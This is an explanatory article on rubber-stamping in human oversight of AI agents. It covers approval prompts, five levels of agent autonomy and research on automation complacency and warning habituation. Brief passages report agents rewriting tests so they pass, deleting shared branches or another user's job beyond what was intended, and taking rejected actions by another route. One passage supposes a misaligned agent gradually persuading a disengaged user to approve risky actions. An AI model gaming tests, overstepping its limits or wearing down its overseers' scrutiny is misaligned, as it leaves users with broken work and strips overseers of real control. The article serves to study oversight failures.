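# Rubber-stamping in human oversight of AI agents

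## AI agents, approval prompts and what counts as rubber-stamping

In the oversight of AI agents, rubber-stamping means approving an action or a result without examining it in a way that could have led to refusal. An AI agent is a software system built on an AI model that completes tasks by taking actions in an environment, such as running commands or using websites. Some of those actions delete files, spend money or expose private data, so many agents request a person's approval before they act. The request protects the user only if the person looks closely enough to notice a bad action.

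### How an agent works

A language model only produces text. To act, it needs a second program, the harness, which gives it tools (a file editor, a web browser, a command line) and carries out its tool calls. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the user's request to the model, which returns either a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder, or a final message, which ends the cycle. After a tool call, the harness runs the command, adds the output to the text the model has already received, and queries the model again. A single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls before the final message.

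Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, gives a small example in its documentation. A user types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". The tests are short programs that check whether the code in auth.ts behaves correctly. The model first requests the command `npm test`, which runs the tests, and three fail. It then reads auth.ts and the test file, edits auth.ts, and runs the tests again. All three pass, and the model reports in one line that it has fixed the bug. Only one of the five tool calls edits the code.

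### Where a person can step in

The harness sits between the model's request and the action, so it can wait for a person's answer before going ahead. But approving single actions is only part of oversight. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they oversaw agents at four stages: setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent, monitoring it as it works, and reviewing the result. A developer could oversee the auth.ts job at all four stages.

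Before the agent starts, the user can write rules for it, such as a list of commands it must never run. The user can also put it into a planning mode, in which it reads the code and proposes a fix without editing anything. In plan approval, the agent asks the user to accept, change or reject its plan before it starts work. According to Anthropic's description of its permission modes, Claude Code lets the user approve the plan and then check each edit, approve the plan and let the work proceed without routine prompts, or have the agent keep planning. A user who picks the second option also approves in advance many actions that the agent would otherwise have asked about later.

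During the job, the user may see permission prompts, each asking them to allow or refuse one specific action before the agent takes it. Claude Code's Manual mode requires approval for most edits and commands, so the auth.ts job could produce three prompts, for the first test run, the edit and the second test run. Auto-approve is a setting that lets the agent act without asking the user. It can cover everything the agent does, or something as narrow as reading files. Refusing a prompt does not usually end the job. The model receives a rejection message instead of the command's output, and it typically tries another approach or reports that it cannot continue.

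The user can also follow the log of actions and interrupt the agent, then review the finished work at the end, often through a diff, which shows the lines the agent added and removed. In the auth.ts job, a diff would show whether the agent repaired the code or took the shortcut of rewriting the tests until they passed. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, found that shortcut in public reports of agents' mistakes. The user can still reject a bad edit at this stage, but it is too late to stop a command that has already sent a password to a stranger.

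### What a permission prompt shows

Zhong and colleagues reproduce an approval prompt from Codex, which a user had asked to replace the word "hello" with "replaced" in a file one folder up. The prompt shows a line of shell script that checks whether the file exists, stops with an error message if it does not, makes the substitution, and then searches the file for both words. The user can choose to approve and not be asked again about `sed -i`, the part of the script that edits a file in place. A programmer fluent in shell script can work out that the script will change one word, but other users can't tell what they are approving. The standing permission is harder to judge than the script, even for the programmer, because it covers edits that the agent has not proposed yet.

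Short commands can reveal even less. Approving `python3 setup.py` runs a program whose contents the prompt does not show. Rust programmers routinely run `cargo build`, which compiles a project along with the outside code it depends on. If an attacker has tampered with that outside code, the build can read the user's private login keys, even though the prompt looks the same as usual.

In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined 21 agent products as of April 2026 and found that 15 ask for approval during a run. Some ask whether to allow the action and give almost no detail. Others display the raw command, and a few add an explanation of the risk. The most informative displays they found were diffs and written plans, which accompanied file edits and plan approvals. Routine requests to run a command usually appeared as a single line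 with no further detail.

A clearer display would not solve everything, because the facts a user needs may lie outside the action, as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two cases adapted from the company's internal incident log. One user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a project), and the agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the closest matching name, which could have belonged to someone else. A prompt could state plainly that the agent was about to delete something, but to see that it was the wrong deletion, the user would have to compare it with what they had meant and know who owned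 the target and whether anyone could restore it.

The person answering an approval prompt also has a stake in the answer. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) observe in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the user of an agent is both its overseer and the person waiting for the task to be done. While pursuing their own goal, users have to follow the agent's plan, remember its earlier actions and judge each new request as an expert would. Refusing a request delays the task immediately, and the benefit of refusing may never become visible.

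### The test for rubber-stamping

Writers on human control of machines used the phrase "rubber stamp" before coding agents existed. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) cites a 2021 warning by Bode and Watts that the human in the loop can become a rubber stamp who confirms the system's choices while understanding very little about how it works or why it made them. According to *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), someone who must click "approve" for every decision but exercises no judgement is not an overseer.

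A useful test for rubber-stamping is whether the reviewer, with the same amount of attention, could have caught a request that should have been refused. If not, the approval was a rubber stamp, even if the actual request was harmless. A reviewer who examines a dangerous command, thinks about it and wrongly allows it has made a different kind of mistake, because that review could have ended in refusal.

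The reviewer must also be able to refuse in practice. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) lists questions to ask about any approval step, including whether the person can stop this exact action and whether they can decide without a forced default or an impossible queue. The author's own approval queue failed this audit. If an agent can still take a rejected action by another route, or if requests arrive faster than anyone can read them, even a conscientious person ends up rubber-stamping, and the design is at fault.

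Deliberate delegation can look the same as rubber-stamping from outside. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that for a throwaway prototype they were happy to let the agent "just run wild", while another read and approved every line of code meant for a larger system. The developer with the prototype had considered what could go wrong and decided that it did not matter much. Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). Several paid less attention to prompts when the agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated workspace that limits what it can reach. The sandbox protects them, and clicking to approve adds no further protection. Such inattention counts as delegation when the person has decided beforehand what the agent may touch and what loss would be tolerable.

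Switching on auto-approve does not prove that a user has weighed the stakes. Zhong and colleagues describe users who turn prompts off to avoid answering hundreds of them in a session, and one practitioner in the study by Salerno and colleagues spoke of crossing their fingers and hoping. These users have not rubber-stamped anything, since they gave no approvals, but they have not made a considered decision either. Salerno and colleagues conclude that tools that learn from a user's past answers should treat a long run of approvals as poor evidence of what the user wants, because it may reflect fatigue or a deadline.

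Review speed can also be a misleading sign of rubber-stamping. A developer who has asked for a test to be fixed can approve `npm test` in under a second, with full understanding, and would stop if the command were different. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same, as a possible sign of waning attention, but the same pattern would appear if users had learned to recognise safe commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a 97% approval rate for permission prompts, but most requests are probably harmless, so that figure mixes careless approvals with correct ones. A more direct measure, which Mitchell and colleagues also propose, is to plant a known error and see whether the reviewer catches it.

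Many real reviews can catch some errors but not others. Some practitioners told Salerno and colleagues that they mainly check the file name in a request, which would catch an edit to the wrong file but not a harmful edit to the right one. *Signals in the Noise* describes a much graver example from war, in which officers took as little as twenty seconds to approve the output of AI-assisted targeting systems. They mainly confirmed a demographic characteristic, so they could hardly have rejected a target for any other reason. Asking which errors a review could have caught is therefore more precise than asking whether a review took place.

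### Fatigue, complacency and bias

Three terms from the study of automation describe how attentive people come to approve without looking.

Approval fatigue is the decline in scrutiny as a person answers many similar approval requests. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) illustrates it with an imagined reviewer who clicks through a malicious action at around the three-hundredth request, whereas a reviewer with only five requests would have read each one carefully.

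Automation complacency is reduced monitoring of an automated system that has worked well. A developer who stops reading the agent's log after a week of runs without errors has become complacent, even if the agent has rarely asked for approval.

Automation bias is following an automated system's output instead of seeking or weighing other evidence. In the auth.ts job, it would lead the user to accept the agent's final report that the bug is gone, without opening the changed file.

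The distinctions matter because the remedies differ. Showing fewer prompts should reduce fatigue, but it doesn't help a user who has stopped watching because the agent seems reliable, and it may give that user less reason to look. Rubber-stamping can also happen when the user is paying attention, because even a rested, careful person asked to approve `python3 setup.py` without seeing the script has little to examine.

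### Longer runs and more agents

How often an agent involves its user is a design choice, which researchers have sorted into five levels of autonomy, and there is pressure to involve users less. Anthropic wrote in August 2026 that its newer models can work for hours on large tasks, and that developers were facing dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day from permission prompts. One practitioner, quoted in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) from an earlier study, said that the code changes saved in a week had grown from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000. That is one person's experience, but it suggests how much there can be to read. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that running agents in parallel multiplies the load. It also makes the work harder to see. An interviewee told Salerno and colleagues that you cannot really perceive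 what an agent's helper agents are doing.

According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), both Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity regard approval fatigue as a core vulnerability, and the major agent platforms have moved beyond plain approve-or-reject requests. In August 2026 Anthropic began replacing most permission prompts in Claude Code by default with an automated check, in which a second AI system decides whether an action may run. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Claude Code also returns to manual approval after the automated check has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session. A user who has grown used to seeing no prompts may therefore get one just when the agent has repeatedly attempted something that looked unsafe.

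## Five levels of agent autonomy, and why the level is a design choice

Agents built on the same model can require very different amounts of user involvement. One waits for an instruction before each step, while another works alone for hours and delivers a finished report. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers have designed it to operate without its user's involvement. The paper's scale has five levels, each named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The user is whoever made the original request, which can be a person or another AI agent.

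### One task at five levels

Feng and colleagues follow a single request through all five levels, from a user who wants help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022. The agent's model, tools and working environment also stay the same at every level. The model can operate a computer through its screen, the tools let the agent browse the web, run code and write documents, and the agent shares an ordinary computer with the user.

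| Level and user's role | Who plans | Who acts | When the agent turns to the user | What control the user keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user | The user, with help on demand | Before any action the user has not requested | The whole workflow |
| 2. Collaborator | Both | Both, often in parallel | Frequently, to share progress and obstacles | Editing the agent's work or taking it over |
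| 3. Consultant | The agent, with the user's comments | Mostly the agent | For expertise, preferences and missing information | Pausing the agent and requesting changes |
| 4. Approver | The agent | The agent | When it is stuck, needs a password or reaches a consequential action | Setting conditions for approval, then allowing or refusing |
| 5. Observer | The agent | The agent | Never | Reading the logs and using an emergency off-switch |

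At level 1, the user breaks the question into parts and decides to start with a web search. The agent suggests search terms when the browser opens, summarises a report when the user clicks a button, and offers code when the user starts to chart a dataset. It may propose an action unprompted, but it acts only after the user approves. It leaves judgements to the user, such as which data source is more reliable. Feng and colleagues think this level suits high-stakes expert work and people learning a skill.

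At level 2, the agent drafts a plan and the user edits it directly. The user has the agent read the reports, and handles the hypotheses and data analysis themselves. Both add their findings to a shared document. When the agent can't open an article behind a paywall, it tells the user, who decides to skip it. If the user notices that the agent is repeating a search or citing articles that don't exist, they can take over that part of the work.

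At level 3, the user can no longer edit the plan directly. For example, the agent proposes a broad literature review, a closer reading of a few works, a set of research questions and then a search for data. The user asks to see the questions before the agent searches for data, and the agent rewrites the plan. As it works, it asks which areas of the literature to explore further and checks its references with the user. The user can comment, pause the agent or send it back to redo a step, but may be unable to take control.

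A level 4 agent shows its plan without inviting comments. The user can list in advance the actions that need approval, such as anything involving a login screen. The agent chooses its own datasets and asks for help only when an analysis tool requires an API key, a kind of password for software. If the user does not supply one, it does the analysis another way. Before writing the report, it proposes a casual document in bullet points and asks the user to confirm.

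A level 3 agent would instead have asked what the user wanted from the report. The difference matters for rubber-stamping because the user has to think of a reply to an open question but can answer a request for confirmation with a click.

At level 5, the agent turns the original request into a finished report with code and figures. When it meets an obstacle, it keeps trying or finds a way around. The user can watch the activity log and shut the agent down, but can't redirect it. Feng and colleagues suggest that the risks of such agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They allow for exceptions where a user's intervention would make the result worse, or where the agent works in a closed environment that contains any harm.

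These are sketches of possible designs. The authors did not build the five versions or compare the reports, but they matched existing products to the levels, using public releases and demonstrations as of June 2025. They placed Microsoft Copilot at level 1, OpenAI's web-browsing agent Operator at level 2, Google's Gemini Deep Research at level 3 and the coding agent Devin at level 4. Their level 5 examples were research systems, including The AI Scientist.

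### Older scales of automation

Engineers began grading automation long before language models. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) introduced a scale of ten levels of automation in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of how people remotely control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. The review focused especially on supervisory control, in which a person directs and monitors a machine that can do some of the work by itself. According to *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan and Verplank wanted to counter the popular notion that a system was either automated or not, and they never intended the scale as guidance for designers.

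In its best-known form, the scale has ten levels, from a person who gets no help from the computer to a computer that decides everything without human input. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion only if the person approves. At level 6, the person has a limited time to veto the suggestion before the computer acts anyway. If the person has walked away from the screen, the computer therefore doesn't act at level 5 but does at level 6. Neither arrangement helps much if the person is present and clicks "approve" without looking.

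A system may automate some parts of a job and leave others to a person, so a single autonomy level can leave out important detail. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore divides the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. Designers can automate each function to a different degree. For instance, an agent could gather and analyse data unsupervised but need a person's permission to act on its findings.

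Parasuraman and colleagues also proposed that designers choose among the levels primarily by how they affect human performance, and secondarily by factors such as the automation's reliability and the consequences of its errors. They reasoned that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. By their criterion, a permission prompt is a good design only if people can answer it well.

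*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for rating the risk of agents that companies build for themselves, places the five levels in this tradition. It also includes the Society of Automotive Engineers' levels of driving automation, as an example of a scale that can serve as a basis for regulation and industry practice. The connection is indirect, since Feng and colleagues cite neither the 1978 report nor the 2000 paper. They build on definitions of autonomy from robotics and on recent scales for AI.

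### One agent, several possible levels

Feng and colleagues use their example to argue that an agent's autonomy is separable from its capability, which is what it can do when allowed to try. The developer keeps the model, tools and environment the same and changes only the points at which the agent must involve its user. If the same parts can produce an agent at any of the five levels, they do not determine its level.

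The harness can pause an agent's actions however skilled the model is, so developers can lower the agent's autonomy without weakening the model. They can raise it again by removing the pause.

The oil company ExxonMobil has kept two of its own systems at a lower level of autonomy than they could technically manage. In *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), Zheng, Dong and colleagues, who work at the company, rate each system once for what it can do and once for what the company permits. They compare the systems to an employee who could do a task alone but still has to seek approval.

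One of the systems looks for gaps in the data from drilling sensors. When asked to "find and fix data gaps", it can locate a gap, diagnose the cause and start a job to fill in the missing data. The company still requires a person to supervise it and approve consequential actions, because a badly managed job could corrupt data that other systems use. The company could also restrict the system to giving advice, and Zheng and colleagues note that this would not require a new assessment of its capability.

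The other system answers questions about oil and gas fields, where engineers review about 20,000 written reports a year. It can plan and carry out analytical tasks, but the company only lets it advise on operations. Nobody can reverse a wrong decision about equipment size once the equipment is down the well.

The two deployments support the claim that an organisation can choose the level separately, but they do not show that the human supervision works. Zheng and colleagues write that nobody can verify the oil-field system's output against an external record of the truth, but also that a human reviewer can catch a flawed recommendation. Both statements can be true only if engineers know enough to spot the flaw and look for it, and the paper gives no figures on how often they do.

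### The difference between agency and autonomy

Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from agency, which they describe broadly as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. In their example, an agent that can use a calculator but can't browse the web has little agency because it can do so little. But it has a great deal of autonomy if it runs continuously in the background and processes large volumes of calculations without supervision. An agent that has many tools but stops to request feedback has more agency and less autonomy.

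Developers can limit an agent by taking away its tools or by requiring a person's involvement when it uses them. A prompt before each email protects only a user who reads it, whereas removing the agent's ability to send email also protects a user who isn't paying attention. The sandbox that some practitioners relied on when they stopped reading prompts closely could still protect them because it limits what the agent can do.

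*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) combines the two in a single scale, on which a higher level means both less input from the user and less code written by the developer. It argues that people cede more control as systems become more autonomous. The background calculator would be hard to place on that scale, because it needs almost no input from its user, but its developers may have explicitly programmed most of what it does.

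*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026), which concerns regulated settings, adopts the separation between autonomy and agency. It argues that neither Feng and colleagues nor the related literature systematically explains the technical means for adjusting them.

### What capability still decides

Capability still limits which levels work well. A developer can let a weak agent write the economic report unsupervised, but the report will probably be bad. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes an earlier framework by Morris and colleagues in which higher levels of autonomy become achievable as AI grows more capable. That is compatible with Feng and colleagues' position, because developers still have to choose among the levels that greater capability makes workable.

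Zheng and colleagues set a maximum level of autonomy for each level of capability. A system that can only return results when called may not rise above the lowest level of autonomy. That rule seems too strict for the calculator agent, which could safely do sums alone. Zheng and colleagues also say that a less capable system may receive more freedom within a tightly limited scope. The maximum depends on the task, since an agent reliable enough to work alone on arithmetic may be nowhere near reliable enough to work alone on economics.

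Asking for help at the right moment also takes skill. At level 1, an agent has to recognise when a choice depends on the user's preferences. At level 3, it needs some idea of what the user knows and when a question would be useful. At level 4, it has to identify consequential actions, which Feng and colleagues acknowledge may be difficult.

A fixed rule avoids the problem, because the harness can stop every file edit however the model judges it. But fixed rules also produce many of the prompts that tire people out. If developers reduce the number of prompts by letting the agent judge which actions need approval, the user is never asked about an action that the agent wrongly considers harmless. A level 4 agent that is poor at recognising danger therefore behaves much like a level 5 agent, even though its developers intended it to ask. This is the most serious practical limit on the separability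 argument.

### Who sets the level

Feng and colleagues write mainly about developers, but users often make the final choice of level. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applied the five levels to 30 agent products available by the end of 2025 and found that most operate across a range. Within a single chat product, ordinary conversation can be at level 1 and a "deep research" mode anywhere from level 3 to level 5. The Index placed OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent at levels 2 to 4 and warned that users of such products may not anticipate when a request will lead to consequential real-world actions.

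Business software can move further between levels. HubSpot's Breeze lets a company build agents for its own workflows. A person is closely involved during setup, at levels 1 to 3, but the finished agent can run at level 5 whenever a change in the company's data triggers it. Breeze requires approval for actions by default, but users can change that setting, and automatically triggered agents can work in the background without approval.

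Other products give users little choice. Staufer and colleagues put Perplexity's browser agent Comet at levels 4 to 5 because users can't easily intervene between sending a request and receiving the result.

These ratings rest on public documents, demonstrations and correspondence with developers, and the team did not test how the agents behaved. Feng co-wrote both the scale and the index, so the index is not an independent check on whether the levels are useful. It does show that a level describes a product under particular settings on a particular job. Feng and colleagues propose certificates of an agent's maximum autonomy, which would have to cover every setting a user can reach.

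Calling the level a "deliberate design decision" can be misleading. The developer chooses the available settings and the default, but a user tired of prompts can then raise the agent's autonomy without deliberating.

### Measuring the level

If autonomy and capability are separate, researchers need separate ways to measure them. *Defining AI Agents* reports that most evaluations of agents' autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. A benchmark is a set of test tasks, such as the 369 computer tasks in OSWorld, and the score is usually the share that the agent completes. That score does not show how much the agent would involve a user outside the test.

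Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation", in which a person or another AI agent stands by to help. It works as follows:

1. The evaluators choose a threshold for success, T, such as completing 80% of the tasks.
2. The agent attempts the tasks without help. If it reaches T, it counts as level 5.
3. If it falls short, the helper takes on the role of an approver and allows or rejects the agent's requests.
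4. If that is not enough, the helper becomes more involved in each new round, moving down through the levels until the agent reaches T.
5. The evaluators use the record of the helper's involvement in the successful round to assign a level.

Rating an agent at level 1 would take five rounds, so Feng and colleagues suggest that evaluators start at the level they expect to assign. They only sketch the procedure and report no results from it.

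The procedure partly measures capability, which it is supposed to exclude. Suppose an agent completes 70% of the tasks alone and 85% with a helper's approvals. If the threshold T is 80%, the agent is level 4. If its developers install a better model that completes 82% alone, it becomes level 5, although its intended relationship with the user hasn't changed. Lowering T to 65% would also move the original agent to level 5, without any change to the agent.

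Design affects the result. An agent that must wait for permission will stall in a round where nobody is there to give it, however capable it is. The rating therefore mixes the help an agent needs with the help its design requires it to request. Feng and colleagues first describe the aim as measuring the involvement an agent requests, then as finding the minimum it needs to succeed. These can differ widely, because an agent may be overcautious and request more help than it needs, or overconfident and request too little. Reporting the two separately would help distinguish the effects of capability and design.

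The evaluation also would not detect rubber-stamping. A helper who approved every request could bring an agent up to the threshold if the agent needed only permission to continue. The record would show that the helper was involved, but not whether the helper would have refused a bad request.

### Approval as a formality

Companies' safety frameworks sometimes treat an agent's ability to complete a particular task autonomously, such as earning its own revenue, as a sign of danger. In the published version of *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng and colleagues imagine a level 5 agent that can earn revenue alone and a level 4 agent that cannot. The two carry similar risks if the level 4 agent needs only a user's simple approval to earn the money, yet a company might consider the level 4 agent safer.

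An approver, unlike an observer, can refuse a request, but a user who approves everything isn't using that power. The level 4 agent then does what a level 5 agent would have done, with a few pauses. Some difference remains, because a request for a missing password stops that part of the work until someone supplies it, and the user could start paying attention at any time. For ordinary yes-or-no requests, though, the level alone gives little protection.

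Among the open questions for level 4, Feng and colleagues ask how to keep users engaged and avoid "meaningless rubber stamping". They also ask how to stop a misaligned agent, one whose objective conflicts with its user's, from gradually persuading a disengaged user to approve risky actions. They have no data on either question. Their scale describes the role a design gives the user but not how well people perform it.

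### Where permission prompts belong on the scale

An agent that asks before every action is low on the autonomy scale. Feng and colleagues use this case to show that a capable agent can have little autonomy, and they list approval before actions among the necessary controls at level 1. By their definition, a developer who answers a hundred prompts in an afternoon is not using a highly autonomous agent, even if the underlying model is very powerful.

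But coding agents do not fit level 1 fully. When Claude Code fixes the tests in auth.ts in Manual mode, it asks before editing the file, as a level 1 agent would. But it also decides which files to read, what is wrong and which change to make, and at level 1 the user does that planning. Parasuraman and colleagues' four functions describe this arrangement better. The agent gathers information, analyses it and chooses an action largely on its own, but needs permission to carry the action out. The user has to approve individual steps in a plan they did not make and may never have seen, which is harder than approving a step they requested.

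The number of requests depends on how many actions the agent takes and what share of them need approval, so the level alone does not fix it. An agent that takes 400 actions and asks about each one produces 400 requests. If it asks about only 2% of them, it produces eight. A user who runs 50 such agents in parallel again receives 400 requests, although each agent is much more autonomous. Longer runs also increase the number of requests.

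High autonomy and frequent approval requests are therefore different conditions, and they strain the user in different ways. Someone answering hundreds of prompts may get tired and stop reading them. If a single request arrives after three hours without one, the user may not be tired, but has not followed the work and may not know enough to judge it. A level 5 agent makes no approval requests, although the user can still accept its finished report without reading it. An experiment in which people click through a long series of prompts tests the effect of frequent requests, and its results may not apply to the other two situations.

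## Why people stop checking reliable systems: theory and earlier experiments

Decades before coding agents existed, researchers had found two reasons why attentive people start approving things without looking. Psychologists and engineers who studied power plants and cockpits found that people stop checking when a reliable machine leaves them too little to do, while security researchers found that people stop reading warnings when they see too many. Either can happen to users of AI agents, depending on how often the agent asks for approval.

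### Too little involvement

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating an industrial process can make the operator's remaining job harder. Designers who think operators are unreliable will automate whatever they can and leave operators the tasks that nobody has worked out how to automate. That usually means watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

Reliable systems are hard to watch because so little happens. Drawing on vigilance experiments published in 1950, Bainbridge wrote that when a source rarely changes, even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on it for more than about half an hour. A plant therefore needs automatic alarms, but someone has to notice when an alarm stops working, and operators do not monitor equipment well once it has run acceptably for a long time. Managers traditionally tried to make operators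 pay attention by having them keep a log, but Bainbridge pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Similarly, a click on "approve" does not prove that a reviewer was paying attention.

An operator who has only been monitoring a process has to act on minimal information when something goes wrong. Someone who controls the process by hand keeps a running mental picture of it that includes predictions and decisions as well as readings. Bainbridge noted that manual operators may arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking control to get a feel for what the process is doing. Skills also fade without use, so a formerly experienced operator may perform like a beginner just when the plant needs unusual skill. A developer has a similar problem when an agent works for three hours before asking its first question.

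Checking the machine's decisions is harder still. A computer can apply exact rules to more factors than a person can, and faster, so nobody can verify in real time that it is following them correctly. The operator can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable, and even that is doubtful if the company installed the computer because human judgement was inadequate. Bainbridge called the job "an impossible task". She also cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which performance was worse with a computer's help, because operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their workload.

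This part of the argument only partly fits coding agents. An experienced developer could often have made the agent's decisions, given more time, and so can judge any decision they stop to examine, but has trouble keeping up with all of them. Mitchell and colleagues, who apply Bainbridge's argument to agents, add that extended use of AI erodes the skills that oversight requires. They also worry that newcomers may never develop those skills if an agent does the work from the start. Much of their evidence comes from other uses of AI, such as writing essays with a chatbot, so it supports the concern but doesn't show how quickly people who approve agents' actions lose their skills.

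Bainbridge's paper is an argument and reports no experiment of its own, but it describes one plant where managers had to be present during the night shift because operators otherwise switched the process to manual. Bainbridge took this as a sign of how much people value using their skill, and described monitoring as both very boring and very responsible work.

### Experiments on complacency

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested how people's monitoring changes when a machine shares the work. Forty people operated a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They did a tracking task and managed the fuel by hand, while an automatic routine checked for system malfunctions. Participants were supposed to catch the malfunctions it missed. In some conditions the routine caught a constant share of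 malfunctions, either low or high. In another, the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes.

After about 20 minutes, participants using an automated routine with constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than those using one whose reliability alternated. The constant conditions included a routine with low reliability, so people can become complacent even about a machine that isn't especially good. They may stop checking simply because the machine has behaved the same way for so long that they no longer seem to learn anything new by checking it.

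When participants only had to monitor the system, they detected failures very efficiently, regardless of the routine's reliability. The lapses therefore depended on other tasks competing for attention. Each session lasted only 30 minutes, so this result is consistent with Bainbridge's half-hour limit. It suggests that users are badly placed to monitor their agents, because many people use an agent so that they can do something else. A reviewer with no other duties might catch more failures, at least in short shifts.

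Later experiments gave little reason to expect experience to solve the problem. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed studies of complacency and automation bias. They found complacency in experts as well as novices, and concluded that practice alone does not overcome it. Automation bias also affected both groups, and neither training nor instructions prevented it. It led people to miss problems that an imperfect decision aid had failed to flag, and to follow the aid's advice when it was wrong. Teams made these errors too, so adding a second reviewer is not a sure remedy.

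Parasuraman and Manzey attribute both conditions largely to attention, which helps explain the result. Expertise makes a person more likely to recognise a mistake once they look at it, but an expert with three tasks still has to decide where to look. Practice with a machine that usually works can make matters worse, because people may take each uneventful session as evidence that it was safe to look elsewhere. A message in an agent's interface telling users to "review carefully" is the kind of instruction that failed to prevent automation bias. Investigators of fatal crashes involving partly automated Tesla and Uber vehicles found that the drivers had been inattentive, so the problem also occurs outside simulators.

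### More automation, and what happens when it fails

If automation reduces attention, more automation might reduce it further. A 2014 meta-analysis of 18 studies examined this. It shares several authors with *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, 2020). Each study compared at least two degrees of automation. A system had a higher degree if it took over more of the four functions, from acquiring information to carrying out an action, or performed one of them with less human help.

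With higher degrees of automation, people performed better and had a somewhat lower workload as long as the automation worked. When it failed, people who had relied on more automation did worse. They also tended to have less situation awareness, which means knowing what a system is doing and what it is likely to do next. The researchers named this trade-off the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

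The benefits were more consistent than the costs. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average rank correlation between the degree of automation and routine performance was 0.51. The average was −0.34 for performance after a breakdown (nine studies) and −0.29 for situation awareness (eleven studies). The average for situation awareness is weak support for a general law because the results were mixed. Five studies found that awareness fell with more automation, four found no effect and two found that it rose.

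The losses were greatest when the automation went from analysing information to choosing actions. Only six of the studies covered this shift, but a plausible explanation is that people who choose an action themselves have to understand the situation first. A coding agent that asks permission for every command still chooses the commands itself, so the user gets involved only after the step that would have done most to keep them informed.

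Most participants in these studies were students doing unfamiliar tasks. The automation often failed by breaking down completely, and participants then had to do the work by hand. A coding agent can instead fail by continuing to work on the wrong thing, with no obvious signal that its user should take over.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, questioned whether the lumberjack effect applies to professionals. They analysed an experiment in which licensed crews carried out realistic procedures in a full nuclear plant simulator. The crews' situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, and they handled failures no worse when more was automated.

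Wickens and colleagues replied that the study had tested the wrong kind of failure. A valve in the simulated plant failed, but the automation, a computerised system that guided crews through procedures, kept working. Good guidance could well help a crew deal with a broken valve. A test of the lumberjack effect would have required the guidance itself to break down or recommend a wrong step. Wickens and colleagues also objected that the study measured awareness by asking crews which plant readings were important, instead of what the readings currently were. The study did not measure routine performance, and with eight crews in each condition it may have been too small to detect a difference. But the crews' own ratings suggested that they felt further out of the loop with more automation.

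The objection about the valve matters most for AI agents. An agent that helps a developer diagnose a broken server plays the same role as the nuclear crews' guidance system, and may leave the developer better informed. Rubber-stamping is a danger when the agent itself proposes something harmful, which the nuclear experiment did not test. Still, Wickens and colleagues acknowledge that their meta-analysis lacked real operators in complex settings, and that whether the effect applies there is an open question. It is too early to tell experienced engineers that every increase in an agent's autonomy will make them worse at handling its failures.

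### Too many requests

Habituation is a decrease in response to a repeated stimulus. The brain compares what it sees with its memory of earlier examples and responds less if they match, without any decision to stop paying attention. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues measured habituation first in the brain and then in everyday behaviour.

In the laboratory experiment, 15 people lay in a brain scanner for about half an hour on each of five consecutive days while an eye tracker followed their gaze. Each day they saw 260 images for three seconds each, including 160 security warnings, and rated how severe each warning was. Half of the warnings always looked the same, while the rest changed appearance, for example by turning red or jiggling. As the warnings recurred, activity in visual areas of the brain fell and people's eyes stopped at fewer points on them.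 Attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to cancel the decline over the week. Attention fell more slowly for the warnings that changed.

The scanner could not show whether people would do anything dangerous, so Vance and colleagues built an app store for a three-week field experiment. Each weekday, students installed and ranked three apps on their own phones, believing the store was unconnected to the researchers. Before each download, the store displayed the permissions the app requested. The instructions told students not to install any app that requested permission to charge purchases to their credit card, delete their photos, record audio at any time or sell their browsing data. Students had to pass a quiz on this rule and knew they could lose their course credit if they reviewed too many such apps.

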